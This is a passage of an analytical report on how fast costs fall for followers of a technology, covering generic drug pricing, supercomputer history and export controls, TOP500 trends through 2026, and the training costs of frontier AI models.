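Hospitals mostly buy generics on price because they can't easily tell which factories are more reliable. Manufacturers therefore earn little from spare capacity or better equipment, and a few low-cost plants may end up supplying most of a market. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious quality problems at an Indian plant owned by Intas, which made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cancer drug the FDA first approved in 1978. Intas halted production, and American hospitals were short of the drug for much of 2023.

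A drug with only one supplier can also become expensive again. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals bought the American rights to Daraprim, a 1950s treatment for a parasitic infection, and raised the price from $13.50 a pill to $750. No patent prevented rivals from making the drug, but the market was small and a new generic needed FDA approval. The first generic arrived in 2020.

### HIV drugs after 2000

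In 2000 a year's treatment with a combination of three HIV drugs cost about $10,000–15,000 in rich countries, and very few of the Africans who needed it could get it. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Three companies had developed the drugs, but Indian law at the time allowed patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, so Cipla could put all three drugs into a single pill without the companies' permission.

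Other countries still had to be willing to import such drugs. Thirty-nine pharmaceutical companies had sued South Africa over a law that would have made it easier to import cheaper medicines, but they dropped the case in April 2001 after an international outcry. That November, World Trade Organization members declared that the organization's patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Patients with no money could not buy the drugs even at low prices. The Global Fund, set up in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR, announced in 2003, bought the drugs in huge quantities, which also gave manufacturers a reason to expand.

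India had to start granting patents on medicines in 2005, so its companies needed licences to copy many newer drugs. The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation, negotiates these licences. The FDA approved dolutegravir, now part of the standard HIV treatment, in August 2013, and the pool had a licence for it by April 2014. A generic combination containing it cost about $75 a year under a 2017 agreement, and less than $45 by 2023. More than 30 million people now take HIV drugs.

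Nearly all of the fall in price happened at the start. Cipla offered the drugs at a price at least 28 times cheaper than in rich countries. Over the next 22 years, the price fell only about another eightfold, or roughly 10% a year, although the drugs also improved. The first drop came from a difference in patent law, not from any advance in manufacturing.

The wait for a copy has since shortened. The FDA approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV infection, in June 2025, and its American list price is $28,218 a year. Gilead, which developed it, had already licensed six companies to make generics for 120 mostly poorer countries. In September 2025 two groups of funders announced deals to supply the generics at about $40 a year from 2027. Brazil and several other middle-income countries are outside the licence, so they can't simply buy the $40 version.

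### Semaglutide in 2026

Semaglutide is the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Ozempic and its weight-loss drug Wegovy. In 2024 Melissa Barber and colleagues estimated that manufacturers could profitably sell a month's supply of the diabetes injection for $0.89 to $4.73. Ozempic's American list price was nearly $1,000 a month.

When companies may sell copies of a drug depends on the country. Novo Nordisk's patents on Ozempic expired in India, China and Brazil in March 2026, a little over eight years after the FDA approved the drug. In Canada, the company had let its patent lapse years earlier by not paying a fee of a few hundred dollars, and a separate period of data protection ended in January 2026. The American patent runs until December 2031, 14 years after approval, which is the most that a patent extension under the Hatch-Waxman Act allows. A six-month bonus for testing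 the drug in children extends protection into 2032.

Competition began to lower the price of semaglutide in India before the patent expired. Dozens of Indian companies were preparing copies, and in November 2025 Novo Nordisk cut the price of Wegovy, its brand of the drug, by up to 37% there. In December the Delhi High Court allowed Dr. Reddy's, one of those companies, to make semaglutide in India for export to countries where it wasn't patented.

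Generics can be delayed even after legal protection ends, as happened in Canada. Dr. Reddy's had hoped to start selling its generic as soon as data protection ended in January 2026, but in October 2025 the regulator asked for more information about the product. When the market opened, no company had an approved generic.

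## From Cray machines to commodity clusters, 1976–2000

In 1976 a supercomputer was a single, specially designed machine costing millions of dollars. By 2000 a university department could match or exceed its performance on many problems by wiring together ordinary personal computers. For most buyers, the obstacle had been price rather than patents. Buyers in the Soviet Union, China and some other countries also faced American export law, which limited the speed of each computer sold to them. These limits became less effective as computers got cheaper.

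### The Cray market

Cray Research, founded by the engineer Seymour Cray, installed its first Cray-1 at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1976. The Cray-1 had a *vector processor*, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers and so suits simulations of explosions or the weather. Its peak speed was 160 megaflops, or 160 million arithmetic operations a second on numbers with decimal points.

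Los Alamos and its rival Livermore had competed for the first Cray-1. The first official customer, an American atmospheric research centre, paid $7.9 million in 1977, plus about $1 million for disks. Cray Research expected to sell perhaps a dozen but sold more than 80 at $5–8 million each, according to Alspaugh Engineering's *About Cray*. The early buyers were government laboratories and agencies, and the first commercial order came in 1978 (Reference for Business).

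Later models were faster and more expensive. The X-MP of 1982 cost about $15 million, and the eight-processor Y-MP of 1988 cost $20 million. Most of the increase over the Cray-1's price was inflation. In constant dollars, the Y-MP cost about 30% more, and its peak speed was 17 times higher.

Cray Research also tried to sell to customers with smaller budgets. In 1991 it introduced a smaller, air-cooled Y-MP and took 55 orders in a year, including its first from the financial industry and its first from Eastern Europe, according to HPE's *A supercomputing journey inspired by curiosity*. But by then, makers of ordinary workstations were pursuing the same customers with cheaper machines.

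### Chips that other buyers paid for

A microprocessor puts a computer's whole processor on one chip. The leading designs of the mid-1990s cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Only personal computers and workstations sold in large enough numbers to recover that cost. The PC market was worth $75 billion and the market for cheaper workstations $30 billion, while the entire production run of the Cray-1 had brought in roughly $400–640 million.

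Chips for the mass market therefore improved faster than anything a company could design for a few dozen laboratories. A Motorola chip of about 1989 ran at 20 megahertz, while new designs in 1995 ran at 200–300 megahertz. By then a single-processor workstation could match one processor of a late-1980s Y-MP, a lag of about seven years.

Supercomputer makers responded by buying the same chips. Cray Research built its T3D from hundreds of Alpha processors, which Digital Equipment Corporation had designed for workstations, and IBM and Intel built large machines in a similar way. Workstation makers moved toward the supercomputer market by putting several processors in one machine. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million.

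The old supercomputer companies did badly, partly because of cheap chips and partly because the end of the Cold War made the federal government a less important customer. Seymour Cray had left Cray Research to run Cray Computer Corporation, which lasted from 1989 to 1995. Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research in 1996 and sold it in 2000 (*Cray Research and Cray computers FAQ Part 3*).

### Beowulf

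In 1994, computing managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a workstation that could process satellite data at one gigaflops, or 1,000 megaflops, for $50,000 (NASA). Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker proposed building it from PC parts. Their first cluster, which they called Beowulf, joined 16 PCs with Intel DX4 processors (Merkey, *Beowulf History*).

The design used cheap components: standard PCs, ordinary office Ethernet, and the Linux operating system, which anyone could download free and modify. Several Ethernet connections worked in parallel to carry more data. A program divided a calculation among the PCs, which worked at the same time and sent each other results over the network.

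The $50,000 gigaflops was only a target. *Commodity Clusters*, a set of course notes, gives that price as about a tenth of what a comparable commercial system cost. Clusters soon passed one gigaflops. Naegling, at Caltech, sustained 10 gigaflops in 1997, and Avalon, a $152,000 cluster of 70 Alpha processors at Los Alamos, did the same a year later.

ASCI Red, which Intel built for the Sandia weapons laboratory at a cost of roughly $50 million, is the obvious machine to compare with them. It was the first computer to exceed a teraflops, or a million megaflops, and it entered the TOP500 ranking in first place in June 1997.

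| Machine | Year | Price | Speed in megaflops | Price per megaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1977 | $7.9 million | 160 (peak) | $49,000 |
| Cray Y-MP | 1988 | $20 million | 2,667 (peak) | $7,500 |
| Beowulf target | 1994 | $50,000 | 1,000 (goal) | $50 |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | about $50 million | 1,068,000 (measured) | about $47 |
| Avalon | 1998 | $152,000 | about 10,000 (measured) | $15 |

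These speeds are not strictly comparable. The Cray figures are peak speeds, which a machine could reach only if it never had to wait for data, so they overstate performance in practice. ASCI Red's result comes from a standard test and Avalon's from a physics simulation. Still, the price of a megaflops fell only about 1.2-fold a year between the Cray-1 and the Y-MP, but about 1.9-fold a year between the Y-MP and Avalon.

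ASCI Red was only about three times as expensive per megaflops as Avalon, because its thousands of processors were also mass-market PC chips. Such chips accounted for most of the saving since the Y-MP. Avalon's buyers saved a further, smaller amount by doing without a custom network. For most users, the difference in total price mattered more. In 1988, $150,000 could not buy a useful fraction of a Y-MP, but in 1998 a department could spend that much on a cluster nearly four times as fast as a whole Y-MP.

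### What clusters did badly

The weak part of a cluster was the network. In the mid-1990s, the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse in both bandwidth and latency than the connections inside an integrated supercomputer.

Suppose a calculation takes one processor 100 seconds. Splitting it among several processors adds time for exchanging data, say 0.2 seconds on a machine with a custom network and 6 seconds on a cluster with an ordinary one. With 16 processors, the computing takes 6.25 seconds, so the custom machine finishes in 6.5 seconds and the cluster in 12.3. With 64 processors and the same exchange times, the custom machine takes 1.8 seconds and the cluster 7.6. Quadrupling the processors makes the custom machine 3.7 times faster but the cluster only 1.6 times faster.

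How much this matters depends on the problem. An animator can give each computer its own frame to draw, and the computers hardly need to communicate. In a weather forecast, each patch of air affects its neighbours, so processors must swap results at every step. Goodman and colleagues report that clusters did well at image analysis and molecular simulations, but could not compete at weather prediction, models of shallow water, or a common type of large equation system in which most coefficients are zero. In most of the cases they cite, adding computers beyond the first 8 to 12 added little speed.

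One simulation of air pollution over Los Angeles suggested that 256 workstations would beat a 16-processor Cray, but only with a much faster network and specially written messaging and file software. Adding those would make a cluster more like the supercomputers it was meant to replace.

Clusters also took more work to run. Cray Research argued that the labour of assembling one and adapting programs to it would cost far more than a Cray of equal raw power. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Los Alamos officials later made a milder case to congressional auditors. They said a cluster was harder to operate than to build because, without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

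Custom networks therefore survived in the fastest machines, where laboratories had problems whose parts depended closely on one another and enough money to solve them. Even the vector processor came back briefly with Japan's Earth Simulator, which in 2002 ran almost five times as fast as the previous leader. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, still uses a network made by Cray.

### Export limits, 1984–2002

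The United States and its allies had restricted computer sales to communist countries since the early Cold War. They gave up controlling the smallest machines first. Manufacturers around the world were selling millions of PCs through countless dealers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on models such as the IBM PC-XT.

Supercomputers seemed easier to control, since only American and Japanese companies made them in any number. The two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales, and at first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a general definition of a supercomputer as anything above 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, which was then twelve years old.

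From 1991 the limits used a new measure, *millions of theoretical operations per second*, or Mtops. Officials calculated it from a computer's hardware without running any programs. It is similar to peak megaflops but also counts other kinds of operation. The main increases, mostly as listed by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, were:

| Date | Limit in Mtops | Where it applied |
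|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | US–Japan definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | US–Japan definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and others |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones | Same group of countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same group, all buyers |
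| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same group, all buyers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Same group, all buyers |

Exporters needed a licence to sell anything faster. After 1996 they could sell to Western Europe and Japan without one, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea remained essentially forbidden.

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is roughly how fast the price of a megaflops was falling. Officials raised it to keep up with the market, usually late and after complaints from industry. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics just after the 1992 election, an employee told him that the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers.

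The controls had some effect. During the Cold War, there were few known cases of communist countries secretly acquiring and using Western supercomputers. But the controls also encouraged countries to build their own machines. India's weather bureau received a Cray under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by this and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers built the Param, which combined Western processors that anyone could buy and reached a peak of 1.5 gigaflops in 1992.

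Enforcement became harder after 1996, when exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military or civilian. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine, according to *Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Officials could visit an exported computer to check that it was still there, but they could not learn from the visit what it was calculating.

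### Why a limit per machine stopped working

Clusters exposed a basic flaw in these rules. The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could import any number of computers below it without a licence and connect them. The network equipment was on general sale, and the software was free.

By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts. The government raised the limit to 28,000 Mtops in August 2000, still less than half of what a buyer could assemble without a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for this reason. One Indian computing centre was advertising its own cluster design while on an American list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes.

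The 70,000 figure probably overstates what those clusters could do. Mtops mostly reflects processor speed and leaves out memory delays and the network, where clusters were weakest. GAO reported that the measure was outdated and could be inaccurate for clusters, so its comparison with the legal limit is rough. A cluster rated at 70,000 might have been slower at forecasting the weather than an integrated machine rated at 28,000. For image analysis and other work that divides easily among processors, the legal limit was no obstacle.

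A better measure would have helped with the first problem but not with clustering. GAO looked at three alternatives that a Commerce Department committee had examined, and none dealt with clustering. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate export controls agreed to replace Mtops, but the new measure still rated hardware by its peak speed.

### When a limit is worth having

Goodman and colleagues proposed a three-part test for export limits that is more useful than asking whether a computer is powerful. An important military use must require a fast computer, a hostile country must be capable of pursuing that use, and the government must be able to control who gets the computer.

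The test gives a range of possible limits. Let U be the speed of the fastest computer that the government can no longer control, and N the lowest speed needed by any important use that requires more than U. A limit L is workable if

U < L ≤ N

A limit below U bans sales that will happen anyway, and one above N allows the sale of computers powerful enough for an important use. If no important use needs more than U, no limit is worth imposing.

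U depends on how hard a computer is to track as well as on its speed. A model is hard to track if its machines are small, thousands of people own them, dealers resell them and owners can upgrade them without help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, which put U at roughly 4,200 Mtops in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. To find N, they asked engineers for the slowest computer on which they could still do their work. Several uses, including radar imaging and the design of acoustic sensors, needed at least around 7,000 Mtops. Another group, including military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000.

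The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in Russia and China, introduced in January 1996, passes the test for that year because it was above U, then 4,800, and no higher than 7,000, the level at which important uses began. It fails in 1997 because U had risen to 7,600. The government could have raised the limit to between 7,600 and 10,000, which would have given up control over the radar work but still protected the weather forecasting. It did not announce an increase until July 1999. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below U from the day it took effect, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

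The weak point of this calculation is U. In 1998 GAO complained that the Stanford team had offered no real evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and had used vague criteria. For example, the number of machines at which tracking became difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from unrestricted foreign suppliers. These are fair criticisms of the exact numbers, but the argument relied more on resale and upgrades of American machines than on foreign competitors. Two years later, GAO's own work on clusters suggested that U was, if anything, higher than the Stanford team had assumed. The team had deliberately left clusters out of its estimate because they were useful for fewer problems.

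The auditors' other objection, that the study had not established which countries could use such computers for which weapons, is harder to answer. The government had not collected that information. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the limits were still viable but much weaker. There were many military uses, but few were at once extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible on a computer anyone could get.

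### Supercomputers and the bomb

Governments had often cited nuclear weapons to justify limits on computer exports. But the first bombs predated commercial computers, and the Office of Technology Assessment had found in 1993 that a country did not need a supercomputer to design a first-generation fission weapon. Strict export limits would therefore matter very little compared with limits on the technology for making fissile material.

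Under the Stanford test, a first bomb cannot justify any limit on computers because it needs far less speed than U. The computing it requires also stays about the same from year to year, while the amount anyone can buy keeps growing. A limit could delay such a bomb only while even modest computers were scarce, and they had stopped being scarce long before 1993.

Fast computers could help established nuclear powers more than new nuclear states. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, concluded that personal computers were adequate for the simple weapons a new nuclear state could make, and that faster machines would help China most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. Simulations can replace some tests, but only for a country with good data from earlier ones. India and Pakistan had just acquired such data by testing in May 1998 and, according to the study, might make better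 use of computers rated at 1,000–4,000 Mtops. By the Stanford estimate, computers of that speed had been uncontrollable since 1995.

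## The widening gap between the top and bottom of the TOP500, 1993–2026

A CM-5 at Los Alamos, made by the company Thinking Machines, led the first TOP500 list in June 1993 with a score of 59.7 gigaflops. The last machine on that list scored about 0.4 gigaflops. In June 2026 the leader scored 2,198 petaflops and the last machine 2.66, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). A petaflops is a million gigaflops, so the last machine in 2026 was more than six million times faster than the last machine in 1993. Over the same period, the leader went from being about 140 times faster than the last machine to about 830 times faster.

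In November 2026 the last-place score, or *entry level*, rose to 2.857 petaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The Chinese machine LineShine remained the leader from June, so the ratio of the top score to the entry level fell to about 770. The ratio often falls this way because the entry level rises gradually, while the top score jumps when somebody finishes a bigger machine. Without LineShine, the June ratio would have been 680.

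Speed is also very concentrated near the top. In November 2026 the ten fastest machines had half the combined speed of all 500.

### What the score measures

To get on the list, a computer's owner runs Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations, and reports the speed. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) write that they and the list's other founders insisted on measured results because manufacturers' own estimates were often outlandish. Some were for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. Linpack also makes processors exchange data, so a loosely connected cluster scores lower than its chips alone would suggest.

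The score measures only progress in hardware. The organisers calculate the number of operations from the size of the problem and restrict changes to the method, so a better algorithm cannot raise a computer's ranking. The TOP500 therefore has no equivalent of the algorithmic gains in AI.

Most programs run more slowly than Linpack. Strohmaier and his co-authors compared the top machine's Linpack score each year from 1993 to 2014 with the speed of the calculation that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. The winning calculations averaged about half the Linpack speed. But the two series grew at almost the same rate, 1.89-fold a year for Linpack and 1.85-fold for the prize winners, so Linpack seems a fair guide to the trend.

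Linpack is a worse guide to who is ahead at a given moment. A newer test, HPCG, depends more on memory and uses equations in which most coefficients are zero, the kind that clusters handled badly in the 1990s. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, but with only 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that first led the TOP500 in 2020, scores 16 petaflops on HPCG, although its Linpack score is only a fifth of LineShine's.

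A third test, HPL-MxP, allows the less precise arithmetic that AI developers mostly use. The American machine El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops (16,700 petaflops) on it and LineShine 7.9. LineShine also draws more power, 42 megawatts against El Capitan's 30. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that export controls prevented the Shenzhen centre that runs LineShine from buying American graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. The centre used Chinese general-purpose processors instead. China still took first place, but the controls may have held it back more in the arithmetic that matters for AI.

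### How long a leading score lasts

One way to measure the catch-up lag is to take a leader's score and work out when it would no longer earn a place on the list. The entry level started at 0.425 gigaflops and grew about 1.91-fold a year until 2008. It would therefore have passed the CM-5's 59.7 gigaflops after

ln(59.7/0.425) / ln(1.91) = 7.6 years

or in early 2001. The next list came out that June, so the CM-5's score lasted about eight years. The same growth rate gives about eight years for ASCI Red, the leader of June 1997.

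The lag can also be measured backwards, from a last-place score to the most recent list it would have led. The scores of past leaders come from TOP500. The entry level in the June 2001 row is an estimate based on the growth rate above.

| List | Last-place score | First place divided by last | Most recent list it would have led | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | about 75 gigaflops | about 100 | June 1993 | 8.0 |
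| June 2015 | 165 teraflops | 205 | June 2005 | 10.0 |
| November 2020 | 1.32 petaflops | 335 | June 2009 | 11.4 |
| June 2026 | 2.66 petaflops | 826 | November 2010 | 15.6 |
| November 2026 | 2.857 petaflops | 769 | November 2010 | 16.0 |

Tianhe-1A, the first Chinese machine to top the list, led in November 2010 with 2.57 petaflops. By June 2011 the top score was 8.16 petaflops, well above the score of the last machine on the 2026 list. The lag has therefore doubled since 2001, and more than half of the increase came after 2020.

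A wider gap explains only part of this. The entry level is 769 times lower than LineShine's score, but would reach it in about ten years if it still grew 1.91-fold a year. It would take 15 years at 1.55-fold, the rate Strohmaier and his co-authors found for the years after 2008, and more than 50 at about 1.14-fold, the rate since November 2020. This calculation shows how much the lag depends on growth at the bottom, but it isn't a forecast.

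### Why the bottom slowed down

Until 2008, speeds on the list grew faster than the 1.59-fold a year of Moore's law. Strohmaier and his co-authors traced the difference to the growing number of processors per machine. In new machines built from ordinary processors, the speed of each processor grew about 1.45-fold a year and the number of processors grew 1.29-fold. Together these give growth of 1.87-fold a year, close to the actual 1.91-fold.

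After 2008 each processor kept improving at the same rate, but the number of processors per machine grew only 1.07-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two rates give the entry level's new growth rate of 1.55-fold a year. Compounded over 11 years, the old rate made last place about a thousand times faster, and the new rate only about a hundred times.

Buyers, then, were no longer adding processors as quickly. At a conference in June 2019, Erich Strohmaier gave the end of *Dennard scaling* as a reason (The Next Platform, 2019). For decades, smaller transistors had let chipmakers raise a processor's clock speed without using more power. Between about 2005 and 2007 this stopped working, because very small transistors leaked too much current and overheated. Chipmakers then put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Doubling the number of cores usually speeds up a program by less than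 doubling the clock speed, which reliably makes it run twice as fast.

Many machines near the bottom of the list belonged to companies, which cared about value for money. When new computers improved less than expected, companies delayed buying or bought smaller ones. Government laboratories had steady budgets and could save for an extra year or two to buy something bigger. Growth in the list's combined speed therefore did not slow until 2013, but a growing share of that speed came from the machines at the top.

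This explanation is a little hard to reconcile with the 2015 analysis, which found that individual processors were still getting faster at the old rate. It leaves open why companies bought fewer of them. A plausible reason is that many commercial programs don't divide among cores as easily as Linpack does, so companies gained less from a new processor than its Linpack score implied. The slow growth continued long after the recession of 2007–09, which is evidence against blaming the recession, as some people did.

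The end of Dennard scaling cannot easily explain the later slowdown. The entry level grew about 1.47-fold a year from June 2015, when it was 165 teraflops, to November 2020, not far below the rate after 2008. Growth fell to 1.14-fold a year only after that. If the earlier trend had continued, a machine would have needed more than 10 petaflops to get on the list by November 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*.

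Fewer owners are also replacing their machines or adding new ones. Until about 2012, each list had an average of 190 new machines out of 500, enough to replace the whole list in about 16 months. TOP500 (2020) reported the fewest new machines up to then since the project began. The November 2026 list had only 27, a record low by a wide margin, according to TOP500 (2026). At that pace, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

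### The price of a machine and the price of an operation

The TOP500 does not rank machines by price or systematically collect their costs. Strohmaier and his co-authors say that extra data of this kind would be useful but needs a precise definition of what to count. The prices below are rounded figures that governments, manufacturers or the press gave for some of the leaders, and they do not all cover the same things. The speed and power figures date from about when each machine first led the list.

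| Machine | First led | Speed in petaflops | Price | Power in megawatts | Price per gigaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 0.00107 | $50 million | 0.85 | $47,000 |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 0.0359 | $350 million | 3.2 | $9,800 |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03 | $100 million | 2.3 | $97 |
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.57 | $88 million | 4.0 | $34 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.9 | $390 million | 17.8 | $12 |
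| Summit | June 2018 | 122 | $200 million | 8.8 | $1.64 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1,102 | $600 million | 21.1 | $0.54 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | 1,742 | $600 million | 29.6 | $0.34 |

Between ASCI Red and El Capitan, the price of a leading machine rose twelvefold, or about sixfold after inflation. The price of a gigaflops, unadjusted for inflation, fell about 136,000-fold. The laboratories spent all of that saving, plus additional money, on faster machines.

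The rise in machine prices was uneven. Japan's Earth Simulator cost more than Summit did 16 years later. Fugaku's price was higher still, at around $1 billion, but it included developing a new processor. American prices have been fairly steady recently. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports a $1 billion deal between the chipmaker AMD and the US Department of Energy for two machines. The first, Lux, entered the list in 14th place in November 2026.

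Power use has risen faster than price. El Capitan uses about 35 times as much power as ASCI Red did. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity to run it all year would cost about $18 million, or 3% of its purchase price.

The price of a gigaflops is falling more slowly than it used to. It fell about 1.75-fold a year from ASCI Red to Roadrunner, 1.5-fold from Roadrunner to Summit and 1.3-fold from Summit to El Capitan. These rates are imprecise because they come from only four machines with approximate prices, but the slowdown is large enough that it is probably real.

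Tianhe-1A's 2.57 petaflops cost $88 million in 2010 and would cost about $0.9 million at El Capitan's price per gigaflops, a fall of about 1.4-fold a year. That price is optimistic for a small buyer, who would not get a national laboratory's discount, although a small machine also needs a simpler network. The fall in power use is easier to check. KAIROS, at a university computing centre in Toulouse, ranked 445th in June 2026, yet it was faster than Tianhe-1A and used 46 kilowatts, about a ninetieth as much power.

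A follower could therefore get Tianhe-1A's speed in less than 16 years. With prices falling 1.4-fold a year, the waiting-time formula gives a wait of eight to nine years for a buyer with $5 million. The 16-year lag is the time until 500 owners had machines at least that fast and had submitted the results.

### Machines that are not on the list

Submitting results to the TOP500 is voluntary. In November 2025 China was known to have exaflops-class machines but no longer took part in the ranking, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). LineShine had never appeared on a list before it took first place in June 2026, and China reported no other large machine that November. Some American academic centres, including the NCSA in Illinois, don't take part either. The best score on the list is therefore only a minimum for the leading edge.

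Most large AI clusters are also missing. Their owners gain little from interrupting a cluster's paid work to run a scientific benchmark, which *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls a distraction. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place with 561 petaflops, is a rare exception. The TOP500's organisers acknowledged in November 2026 that growth had moved to "AI factories", according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026).

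The missing clusters distort the bottom of the list as well as the top. KAIROS appears from its core count to have just 64 Nvidia GH200 processors, so many fairly small AI clusters could qualify. If their owners all submitted results, the entry level would be much higher and the lag shorter. So some of the slow growth since 2020 probably reflects who submits results and what they buy, rather than what a follower can afford.

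### AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to cover the machines that the TOP500 misses. It collects public information on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, which account for an estimated 10–20% of the world's total AI supercomputer performance. The performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. This growth came from more chips and better chips, each contributing roughly 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost and power use both doubled every year.

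The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, needed 300 megawatts and contained about $7 billion of hardware. It cost about 12 times as much as El Capitan and needed ten times as much power. Their speeds are harder to compare, because the study counts 16-bit operations and Linpack uses more precise 64-bit ones.

The top TOP500 score grew about 1.5-fold a year from Summit to El Capitan, while the performance of AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. But the cost of the largest AI machines also doubled every year, so their performance per dollar rose only about 1.26-fold a year, almost the same as the 1.3-fold for the laboratories' machines. The AI companies pulled ahead mainly by spending more. The US government paid about $600 million for Frontier and the same for El Capitan.

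Ownership also shifted from governments and universities to companies, whose share of the performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. By country, the United States had about 75% and China 15%. These shares are approximate because the dataset is missing much of the world's computing, and they may be too low for countries or companies that publish little.

The study extrapolates that, if the trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Few buyers could pay that much, and the power may be harder to obtain than the money.

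Newer estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, suggest that the build-out has continued. As 翁 reports them, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the world now has the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used in Eagle. Five American cloud companies held about 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

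Eagle has 14,400 H100s, so the world's AI chips are equivalent to about a thousand Eagles. All 500 machines on the November 2026 list together have the Linpack speed of about 35 Eagles. This comparison exaggerates the difference for scientific work, because Epoch AI rates chips by their usefulness for AI and some newer ones are poor at 64-bit arithmetic.

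## Frontier AI spending and the falling cost of a fixed AI capability, 2017–2026

A company that owns $7 billion of AI hardware may train one model on it for three months, then use it for experiments, for the next model or to answer customers' questions. Only part of the $7 billion is therefore a cost of training the first model, and the estimate of that cost depends on how much of the hardware's price one assigns to it.

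Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each training run for the value its chips lost during the run. They assumed that progress in hardware took about 28% off a chip's value each year, which gives roughly

hardware cost = 0.32 × value of one chip × chip-years of training

The factor is 0.32 rather than 0.28 because a chip loses value fastest at the start of the year. If a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips worth $20,000 each, the run takes about 2,740 chip-years and costs $17.5 million, although the chips cost $200 million. The gap was even wider for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its final run cost about $40 million, including electricity, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. Unless it rented hardware, a newcomer would need a sum closer to the purchase price before it could start.

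Across 41 models whose training runs were among the ten largest at the time of release, training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead roughly doubled the cost estimates but gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4's cost at 2.4-fold a year gives about $200,000 for a leading model in early 2017 and about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

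### The bill beyond the final run

The final training run accounted for less than half of GPT-4's hardware cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware for the whole project, including experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments, cost about $90 million, up from $4 million for GPT-3. The estimate is rough because it assumes, based on what a few developers had disclosed, that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run.

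Staff were the other large expense. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284. Across the four models studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29–49% of development costs, while energy made up only 2–6%.

These estimates leave out the cost of data, and that omission has probably become more serious. An Epoch AI newsletter reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data. Some of that money buys practice tasks that automatically score a model's attempts.

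Serving users is another cost, which grows with the number of questions people ask. A developer can limit it by raising prices or turning customers away. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand was growing much faster than the world's capacity to meet it.

### Better models from smaller runs

A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures its prediction error, so lower is better. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. From late 2024, developers made much larger gains from this second stage.

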